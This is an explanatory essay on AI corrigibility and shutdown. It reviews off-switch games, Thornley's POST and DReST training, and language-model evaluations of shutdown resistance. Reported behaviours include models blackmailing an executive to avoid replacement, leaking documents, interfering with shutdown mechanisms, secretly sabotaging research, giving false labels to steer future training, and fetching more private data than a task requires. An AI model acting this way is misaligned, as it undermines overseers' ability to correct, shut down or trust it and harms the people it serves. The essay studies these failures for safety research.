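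This might not matter much if the agent ends up with the right goal, but it could learn the wrong one and stop listening. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave give the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you're embarrassed about your plain tastes. Carey had already argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that people should be able to redirect an AI system even if its code contains mistakes, including mistakes in its starting beliefs about what they want.

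A commenter on *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* explains why fully updated deference worries many researchers, though not everyone considers it a strong objection to building uncertain agents. These researchers wanted an agent that would accept correction even if they had failed to teach it the right values. If the agent stops accepting correction once it finishes learning, they still have to make sure it learns the right values. This seems correct, and it means that uncertainty is more useful as a temporary safeguard than as a permanent one.

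### Staying switched on

The original game also ends after one decision, so a robot that accepts being switched off loses no future reward. Freedman and Gleave considered a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to switch off. If it obeys, it scores 0. It stays on instead, because it can then propose the other action in the next round and score 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds.

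They suggest letting the person say "wait" as well as "switch off". A person who sees that the robot has something better to offer can then tell it to wait. If the person tells it to switch off, the robot can infer that nothing it might do later would be worthwhile. This works if the person is perfectly rational, but judging a long plan is harder than judging a single action, so people will probably make more mistakes as the game gets longer.

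Asking about one small step at a time would make people's judgments more accurate but take a lot of their time. A household robot that asks before picking up each mug is almost useless. If each question reduces the value to the gardening robot's owner by 0.6, asking is worth at most 0.4, and the robot does better by cutting down the tree without asking.

Freedman and Gleave point out that these failures are often mild. The robot that stays on doesn't carry out the action the person rejected, and it usually pauses or asks again, so an immediate disaster is less likely. But the robot still refuses to switch off because it might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts.

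An agent that would wait for permission on its own may also stop waiting when other agents are present. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money. If both wait, their manager might approve only the other agent's campaign, so each prefers to launch its own without asking. They expect scores of −0.10 and 0.10 when both launch, compared with about 0.4 each when both wait. The problem disappears when the combined value of the two campaigns is the sum of their separate values, but Agrawal and colleagues found that even small departures from this can bring it back.

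### An agent that prefers not to learn

Neth questions the more basic assumption that an agent will always want to learn. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his proof assumes that the agent maximizes its average score and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the exact rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. No realistic agent can be certain that it will update perfectly, since the calculations are too hard for large problems and its hardware could fail.

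This shows that the proof doesn't cover every agent, but it's hard to know how often real agents would refuse to learn. Neth's point about misleading answers seems more important in practice. Alice might mumble, lie or be wrong about what she wants. Rob is already 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, so an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make it book without asking. The gardening robot tolerated errors up to 33% because it was much less sure what its owner wanted.

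Rob could still listen to Alice's answer, since listening has no downside. But if the error rate is 2%, it will book the hotel whatever Alice says, because it will attribute a refusal to a mistake. So an agent can value information about people's wishes without letting those people decide anything.

Whether Rob defers therefore depends on its starting beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was attractive partly because designers wouldn't have to specify exactly what people want. Neth argues that they have to specify the right starting beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard. An AI with strange starting beliefs could turn the sky permanently orange to stop climate change, without asking anyone first.

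Some researchers have therefore proposed making deference a goal of its own. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with five objectives in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, keeping the off switch accessible second, and the task last. Benavoli and colleagues also give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the task. An agent like this defers even when it thinks it knows better. In MIRI's account of Carey's argument, obedience to a shutdown command might then depend on one small piece of verified code, rather than on everything the agent believes about human values. The agent can be uncertain about its task and still have a clear instruction to defer.

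### Who reveals the goal and who holds the options

The dinner robot and the gardening robot both want information, but the dinner robot has to wait for it. Its guest will name a dish only after the shops close, so the robot buys the ingredients for both dishes. The gardening robot's owner can answer straight away, so the robot has no need to prepare and gives up control instead.

The two examples also test different things. The gardening robot can't acquire anything except the right to act without permission, so its willingness to ask doesn't show that it would gather few resources. A robot that could buy things could ask permission for every purchase and still end up with a great deal of land and machinery if its owner kept saying yes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues inferred the robot's incentives from a mathematical game and didn't measure how much a real system would acquire.

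An agent waiting to learn its goal needs its options kept open, but someone else can do that for it. Suppose the dinner robot's employer has both dishes in the fridge and promises to hand over whichever one the guest chooses. If the robot trusts the promise completely, it expects to score 1 without buying anything, compared with 0.9 if it buys both dishes. If the employer might break the promise and leave the robot to guess, the robot should rely on the employer only when it is more than 80% sure the promise will be kept, and buy both dishes when it is less sure than that.

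This suggests that designers could reduce an uncertain agent's need to acquire resources by holding them for it and reliably providing them when the goal becomes clear. But the agent has less reason to depend on people if it can work out the goal from their email, or if it expects them to switch it off by mistake before they tell it the goal.

Who sets the goal also matters. A robot might gather money, passwords and equipment so that it can carry out any order its owner might give. It could then be just as useful to a thief who learns how to give it orders.

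## An agent with deliberate gaps in its preferences

Freedman and Gleave's robot stayed on because it expected to score more points in later rounds. It would lose that motive if it had no preference about how many rounds it played. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents that want as many points as possible in any given number of rounds but have no preference about the number itself. Their designers would have to deliberately leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

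### Gaps and ties

A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but can leave a gap in place, as when slightly higher pay didn't help the person choosing between a job abroad and one near ageing parents. If you can't decide between learning the violin and learning to sail, a £20 discount on the sailing lessons probably won't settle it. You prefer the discounted lessons to the full-price ones, but you can't rank either against the violin.

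Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers sailing if it always chooses sailing, and it has no preference if it chooses at random. Agents choose at random in both ties and gaps, so you distinguish the two by slightly improving one option. The agent will now always choose that option if the two were tied, but not if there was a gap.

### No preference for running longer

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that, under some innocent-looking conditions, agents will try to stop people pressing their shutdown button if they prefer it unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if they prefer that. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button.

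A safer agent would therefore have no preference about when it shuts down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the main principle Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a course of events, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. Under POST, an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

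For example, an agent might prefer making five paperclips in an hour to making four, and making 900 in a day to making 800. But it would have no preference between making four in an hour and making 900 in a day.

Ties couldn't replace the gaps. If making four paperclips in an hour and making five in an hour were both exactly as good as making 900 in a day, they would be exactly as good as each other, and the agent would have no reason to make the fifth. With gaps, the agent can prefer more paperclips to fewer in an hour, and more to fewer in a day, without preferring the day to the hour.

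Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent doesn't have to believe that people know better than it does. It could have a completely wrong goal and still not mind shutting down.

### Paying to change the odds

Thornley argues that choosing at random between short and long trajectories doesn't mean an agent will also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a capable agent outside the laboratory never knows for certain how long it will run. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely but not impossible, so the agent is choosing between different probabilities of short and long trajectories.

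POST therefore needs the added condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. In Thornley's example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the shop assistant a dollar to bias the wheel.

Thornley applies this to shutdown in another example. The agent loses one paperclip by resisting shutdown, but resisting makes it likely to run for two steps instead of one.

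| Choice | Chance of one step | Paperclips in one step | Chance of two steps | Paperclips in two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but one that satisfies POST and the added condition compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls such an agent neutral because it never gives up anything to make one length more likely than another.

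The argument works only if the agent has to give something up to resist. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because it can't make paperclips with the time and electricity it uses to resist. People can also make the agent lose more by resisting, as Thornley suggested in an earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem*.

In a stranger exception, the agent would take its survival after resisting as a sign that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting would then look worse if it ran for one step and better if it ran for two, and neutrality wouldn't settle whether to resist. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be an even better sign of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

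### Rewarding variety

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train agents to satisfy POST. They called it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent plays the same small game many times and earns less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin is:

λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m

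Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could have collected in the length it chose, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two game lengths. In the first four rounds, the agent chose the long game three times and the short game once. If it collects as many coins as possible in the fifth round, its reward would be 0.9 in a long game or about 1.11 in a short one. Because the number of coins collected is divided by m, long games don't give a higher reward just because they contain more coins.

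The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that under every optimal strategy, the agent chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as it can.

The experiments used gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent has four moves, or eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. It can reach a coin worth 2 with four moves and one worth 3 with eight. An ideal DReST agent presses the button half the time and gets the best available coin either way.

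Usefulness is the average share of the available coins, by value, that the agent collects in the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is. If p is the probability of a long game, neutrality is:

−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

The neutrality score is 1 if the agent splits its choices evenly between two trajectory lengths, 0.72 for an 80–20 split, and 0 if it always chooses the same length. Thornley and colleagues' agents became useful and neutral, and they learned to collect coins nearly as quickly as ordinary agents, but each had trained on only one board.

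In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would behave the same way on boards they had never seen. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 boards, then tested the networks on 200 others.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new boards | Neutrality on new boards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
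| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful on the training boards, but the DReST agents did better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from learning the training boards too closely.

### Language models that pay less to keep running

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of these games. They then offered it a chance to influence a human overseer so that it could run for longer. It took the chance 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward. But 47% is close to the 50% expected from a random choice between two options, so the training might just have made the model more random.

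In June 2026, the same team published better evidence in a new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between short and long tasks with certain outcomes, then tested them on 500 choices with uncertain outcomes. In these choices, as in the paperclip table, a model could raise its average score by making early shutdown less likely, but doing so lowered its score at each task length.

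| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of choices where influencing shutdown was its likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

The team hadn't trained the models on choices like these, so the results support Thornley's argument that POST leads to neutrality. Randomness alone doesn't seem to explain them, because it would have moved Llama towards 50%.

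A fully neutral model, though, would never give up score to influence shutdown. A model that does so 30% of the time has a 97% chance of doing it at least once in ten independent opportunities. Llama may also have learned a cruder lesson than intended, because it was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. Qwen did influence shutdown in those cases, as the theory predicts.

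### Sure losses and closing gaps

A traditional objection to gaps is that they lead to sure losses. Suppose you have a voucher for sailing lessons and £20 in cash. You have no preference between this and a voucher for violin lessons, so you agree to swap. Then someone offers you a sailing voucher for your violin voucher, and you swap again. You now have the sailing voucher you started with, but not the £20. If an agent closed its gaps to avoid losses like this, it might end up preferring to run for longer.

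Thornley replies that an agent can plan ahead and stick to its plan. You could refuse any swap that would leave you with something worse than you had before. But then you would be treating the violin lessons as better than the sailing lessons, at least for now, so your past choices would have partly closed the gap between them.

Thornley's better reply is that the gaps serve their purpose in training. Once people deploy the agent, every option has some chance of every length. Under a few more conditions, Thornley proves that the agent can rank all such options by adding up its expected score for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Nobody can then exploit its gaps, because it never has to choose between unranked options.

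The agent can still be inconsistent over time. Suppose it has earned $2, and a coin toss will decide whether it can earn $3 more or nothing. If it can earn the $3, there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. If it can't, it will run to the end. Across the cases where it runs to the end, it finishes with $2.50 on average. Before the toss, it could build a robot that would cut the chance of shutdown from 80% to 20% if the $3 turns out to be available. The robot would raise that average to $3.33, and the agent would still have $2 if it were shut down early. A neutral agent would build the robot if it were free, even though it wouldn't spend money to resist shutdown after the toss.

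If the robot cost $1, the agent wouldn't build it. Thornley expects that such schemes, and any attempt by the agent to rewrite its own preferences, would use some resources. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend extra resources to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

Helpers are a more serious problem. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, co-author Thornley concedes that POST guarantees nothing about them, because a neutral agent will create helpers if they improve its results at every trajectory length. He points out that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a capable helper that isn't neutral would be difficult to train. But the agent could instead hire another company's AI system that has no such gaps in its preferences, and that system might resist shutdown for its own reasons.

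### Will the training last?

A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* doubts that developers could instil these preferences so firmly that they would hold in new situations. If developers could do that, the commenter argues, they could make an AI system reliably honest instead.

Cullen and colleagues accept that POST would be a poor safeguard if it were as hard to instil as good values. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a trainer can easily see how long an agent ran but may not be able to tell an honest answer from a clever lie. This is a good reason to expect more accurate rewards, but they don't guarantee that a much more capable agent will learn the intended rule. In experiments, the training carried over to new boards and new written choices, which is encouraging, but the agents tested were far from being able to really disable an off switch.

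### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this kind of training reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short game or 1,000 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game, while a neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 501 coins. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because that measure compares the coins an agent collects only with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning of "useful".

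Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you'd rather have kept your money whether or not you go to jail, which ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by pointing out that a neutral agent has no preference for the longer game, whereas you do prefer freedom to jail. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but its owner may want the 1,000 coins.

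The loss should usually be smaller outside these games, because owners can keep a useful agent running without its help. Neutral agents can also invest. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 now or $3 later, with a small chance of shutdown in between. Waiting loses $1 if the agent is shut down early and gains $2 if it isn't, so an agent that gives both cases equal weight will wait.

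Thorstad also doubts that a solution with such drawbacks is necessary. Thorstad's dog likes to eat things it shouldn't on walks, but drops them when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues propose similar preferences about shutdown, which depend on the instruction a person gives. But a dog that obeys when told may learn to eat where nobody can see it. An AI system that stops when asked would need some further reason not to prevent the request, whereas a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to prevent it.

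### Resources within each length

POST removes a motive to keep operating, which is one kind of power, but not the motive to gather resources. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible still wants wire, machines and money, whether it has a day or a year.

Thornley describes a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button, just because that is the most convenient place. Thornley proposes installing several buttons, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. This would let people shut the agent down, but until they did, it could keep building factories.

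A neutral agent would also protect itself from anything that doesn't count as shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a neutral rubbish-collecting robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing the road. For the same reason, a neutral agent might guard its electricity supply or try to weaken a rival.

Neutrality could even make an agent more willing to take things. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it keeps running, but stealing raises the chance of shutdown before then from 1% to 99%. That risk would deter an ordinary agent, because honesty earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more whether it shuts down early ($2 instead of $1) or not ($102 instead of $101).

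Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. This reply seems reasonable for a theft of $2, but less so if the first theft does great damage.

The experiments measured whether agents tried to affect how long they ran. They didn't measure whether agents gathered resources, because the coins were the agents' goal and had no other use. The claim that neutral agents would gather resources is an inference from their preferences.

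An agent with gaps everywhere in its preferences couldn't rank any outcomes, so it wouldn't give anything up to bring one about. It would seek little power but also do little work, and its actions would depend on chance or on whoever influenced it. POST leaves open only when the agent shuts down, and a neutral agent leaves that to whoever controls the shutdown signal. Company directors with plural duties, by contrast, could settle the open questions in their own favour.

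Designers might try adding a similar gap for money, so that the agent preferred one outcome to another only if both left it equally rich. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't give anything up to get richer. But it couldn't run a lemonade stand, because it wouldn't spend $1 on lemons to earn $2. It might also still seek power in forms other than money, such as by collecting passwords.

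## Language models given clear, conflicting or missing goals

Proofs about robots show what an agent would do under certain assumptions, but not what existing AI systems do. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to study because researchers can change a model's goal by rewriting a sentence of its instructions, then run the same scenario hundreds of times.

### A goal, a threat, or both

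In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in stories about fictional companies. Each model played Alex, an assistant that could read a company's emails and send its own. In the best-known story, Alex discovers that an executive plans to replace it later that day and is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement.

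In one version, Alex's goal was to serve American interests, the company was moving away from that goal, and the replacement would work against it. In another, the researchers assigned Alex no goal, and the replacement had the same priorities as the company and Alex. They also tested a conflicting goal without any threat, in a story where Alex could leak secret documents to a rival company that shared Alex's goal. The table shows how often five of the models took the harmful action in 100 runs.

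| Model | Conflicting goal and threat (blackmail) | Threat, no assigned goal (blackmail) | Conflicting goal, no threat (leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither a conflicting goal nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run.

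Fifteen of the 16 models blackmailed the executive at least sometimes when they had a conflicting goal and faced a threat, and all 15 did so less often when they had no assigned goal. A missing goal may reduce blackmail, but we can't tell how much of the drop it caused. The researchers had also made the replacement less objectionable, because it no longer opposed anything Alex stood for.

Models without an assigned goal often gave their own reasons for resisting. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities, or made up a rule that allowed self-preservation. When the instructions leave out a goal, what the model learned in training can take its place, which may be why Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved so differently.

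The goal's content also had a large effect on leaking. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's plans but with no threat of replacement. The model leaked documents under all eight, at rates from 2% for a goal that put ethical principles first to 84% for one about individual autonomy. The ethical goal gave Alex a reason not to leak, much as caring about fairness gives Thorstad a reason not to rob a bank.

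### Did the prompt supply a goal anyway?

Even when the researchers assigned Alex no goal, they told it to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Critics said this line practically encouraged the model to protect itself. The blogger thezvi collected both sides of the argument in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

One of the critics, who writes as Nostalgebraist, tried to make the story more realistic. In the new versions, a company was simply switching one product from Claude Opus 4 to another developer's model. Opus 4 accepted the change in only about half the runs, although it rarely resorted to blackmail. Nostalgebraist then removed the disputed line from one version, and Opus 4 showed no sign of self-preservation in ten runs. But removing the line from Anthropic's original story did not stop the blackmail, and Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's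 study, also replied that the behaviour persisted without it.

Both sides seem partly right. The line can make a big difference in a mild scenario, but models can behave harmfully without it in an extreme one. Anthropic itself reported that removing language that gives a model a strong goal reduced the harmful behaviour. The "no goal" condition was closer to an unspecified goal, because the researchers told Alex that it had goals without naming any.

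*SchemeArena* (2026) varied the goal and the pressure separately and measured how often models schemed, which roughly means secretly working against the people they serve. With an explicit long-term goal, four models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs, and adding pressure made little further difference. Some scheming occurred even without a goal or pressure. A clear goal was the main cause of scheming in that study, and models schemed less without one.

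### Newer models

Many developers have since trained their models not to behave like this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In an independent 2026 comparison of 22 models from nine developers, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs, even when their instructions said that nobody would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%.

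That comparison grew out of *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which tested smaller models. Adding three lines that allowed one small model to use personal information in pursuit of its goals raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. These lines broadened the model's permissions without making its goal vaguer.

They also tested the threat without a conflicting goal. Smaller models then almost never blackmailed anyone. DeepSeek Chat, a larger model, did so in 24% of runs, compared with 72% when it also had a conflicting goal. So a missing goal still seems to reduce blackmail, but it may prevent it less reliably in more capable models.

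The newest models' rates may be misleadingly low, because these models often recognise the story as a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure and found four: secretly sabotaging research, helping a user cover up fraud, giving false labels, and coaching an employee to leak confidential information. In the sabotage scenario, a research team asked models to carry out an experiment that the models might consider wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Most other models that interfered told the team what they had done. The researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until a failure occurred, so the results don't estimate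 how often these failures happen in practice.

The experiment on false labels is the most relevant to ambiguity. In it, models were asked to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, for example because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the judges also learned that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse.

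Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. Its error rate fell to 17% when the wrong label would discourage refusals instead of encouraging them. Some judges justified the wrong label by deciding that the model had complied with a higher instruction, such as its developer's ethical guidelines.

The researchers then closed this loophole by defining any refusal as non-compliant. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 7%, but in 76% of cases it now gave no valid label, usually because it openly declined to choose. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time under the stricter rule, after being wrong 74% of the time under the looser one. The looser rule had given the judges discretion, and they used it to influence how developers would train future models, which is a kind of power even if the judges meant well.

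Judges from other developers made far fewer of these errors, which isn't surprising because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Models with different values might misuse a loose rule in other cases.

### Which instruction comes first?

An ambiguous goal is different from an ambiguous order of priority. If a manager tells a waiter to "give the guests a nice evening", the goal is ambiguous. If the manager says "serve every table" and "close at ten", both instructions are clear, but the waiter doesn't know which to follow when a table is still waiting at ten.

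Most tests of whether models resist shutdown interrupt them partway through a task. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. They gave each model a simple task, such as solving a few maths problems, and warned it partway through that it was about to shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

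Researchers at Google DeepMind had meanwhile built a similar test to find out why this happened. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down, so trying to save its work first counted as a failure.

| What Gemini's instructions said about shutdown | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Allow it | 84% |
| Allow it, because this comes before every other instruction | 100% |
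| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace Gemini | 100% |

When the researchers asked Gemini to shut down only after it had finished the maths, it always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results, both with the clearer instructions and with shutdown after the task. The researchers concluded that the models had resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of self-preservation. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle.

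The two sets of results are largely compatible. Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer and stronger instructions changed the models' behaviour, though the clearer ones did not always stop the resistance. The DeepMind researchers tried that clearer wording and found it less effective than their own. However, they tested only three models, so their wording might not have worked on all 13 that Schlatter and colleagues tested.

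Some critics of the DeepMind interpretation objected that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. They are right, and the same is true of the chess robot that resists being switched off. But one sentence about priorities stopped the behaviour. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether developers can foresee every conflict that needs such a sentence.

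In these tests, ambiguity increased resistance to shutdown. The maths task was clear, but the model had to decide for itself whether finishing it was more important than shutting down. Models that have learned to complete tasks may well put the task first. The company directors who could weigh employees against shareholders had a similar choice, though training, rather than personal pay, seems to have influenced the models' choice.

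A model may also be unsure whether the person asking has any right to shut it down. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of models doing programming work. They gave seven recent models a way to check whether each request came from their operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

Most models were more likely to keep working after a shutdown request when they couldn't verify it. On one set of tasks, the rate of failing to stop rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 12% to 48% for Qwen 3.8 27B. Refusing an unverified request isn't always a mistake, because anyone might have sent it. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Models that stopped more reliably for real requests also tended to obey more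 of the fake ones.

Even when models could check the request to stop, some confirmed that it was genuine and carried on, often explaining that the task came first or that they had nearly finished.

### A goal divided among roles

Companies usually divide a large goal into smaller jobs. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, the study mentioned earlier in which groups of agents were more effective but less ethical than single agents. They compared each group with one agent running the same model, on ten consulting problems and two programming tasks. The consulting problems were inspired by cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies.

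In one consulting problem, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A group of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinance automatically. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 and 0.35.

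The manager split the problem into jobs, such as searching the web and projecting profits. Agents tended to ignore an ethical limit if the manager hadn't written it into their job. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others often ignored their emails and later stopped including them. In the programming tasks, agents often approved each other's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

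Shen and colleagues measured ethics by how well the proposals followed Anthropic's published rules for its models. A single agent could score perfectly by refusing to help, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference between single agents and groups. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the groups' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents.

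The effect depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores between groups and single agents fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consulting problems. The difference stayed the same on a news recommendation task, where groups recommended more misinformation. The researchers found no general difference between groups and single agents with the GPT models they tested. The group's structure, such as whether it had a hierarchy, mattered much less than the choice of model.

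Dividing a goal seems to move part of the risk. Each agent may have a narrower and clearer goal, but the ethical limits now depend on whoever divides the work and whoever assembles the final proposal. Simon found something similar in Milwaukee, where officials who shared a vague purpose for their playgrounds each replaced it with a smaller one.

But Shen and colleagues measured the quality of proposals, not how much power anyone gained. The closest they came to seeing a transfer of power was when agents who objected lost their influence over the group's result.

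### The same questions during training

A model's response to a scenario can also change a great deal during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 published versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training. They used another model to judge whether each answer included reasoning such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people to achieve a goal.

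| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on problems with checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

In the last stage, the model earned rewards for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The figure did not keep rising, which suggests that training a model to pursue a clear goal does not always make it seek power. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a narrow reward for correct answers gives a model little reason to gather resources or protect itself. Penalties for departing from a starting model may instead have limited how far the trained model's behaviour could change.

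This evidence is fairly weak. Two judges disagreed on 45% of the answers at step 200 and 12% at the end. The drop in such reasoning could also mean that the model wrote it down less often but was just as likely to act on it. A larger model from the same family showed a similar drop, from 36% to 22%, but the researchers tested it only twice, after the example answers and at the end of training. None of this isolates the effect of a vague goal, because the scenarios stayed the same throughout.

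### Do vague requests make agents take more?

The blackmail and shutdown tests mostly measure how a model reacts to a threat, rather than whether it seeks more power. A model could resist shutdown without gathering any resources, just as a person could blackmail an employer to keep a job without trying to get a bigger one. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which is about communities of AI agents, explicitly distinguishes self-preservation from power seeking. It counts taking just enough food to avoid starving as self-preservation, and attacking others when already well supplied as power seeking.

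A few tests from 2026 measure what agents take. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models access to private data such as bank and medical records. They wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, and decided in advance which tools (functions that fetch particular records) an agent needed. The models used almost exactly the right tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many as they needed when requests were vague.

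Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose an agent thinks that missing a necessary record is r times as bad as fetching an unnecessary one. It should then fetch any record whose probability of being necessary is above:

1/(1 + r)

If r is 4, the threshold is 20%. With a precise request to check a current account, only the balance is above the threshold. A vague request about someone's finances might also put the savings account and recent payments above it. The robot that bought both fish and lamb did something similar.

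This is the most direct evidence that vague instructions make language models take more access, but someone who makes a vague request may want more help. Someone who asks "How am I doing for money?" would probably be glad to hear about their savings. The researchers used the same list of necessary tools for all three versions of a request, so they counted this extra help as excess. Human raters judged most of the extra access unwanted or neutral, especially for precise requests. The agents also gained only information, and had no opportunity to use it for anything beyond the request.

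*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real-world cases in which an agent went beyond what its instructions allowed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can gradually give itself more access than it needs because the access looks useful, even though nobody has tricked it.

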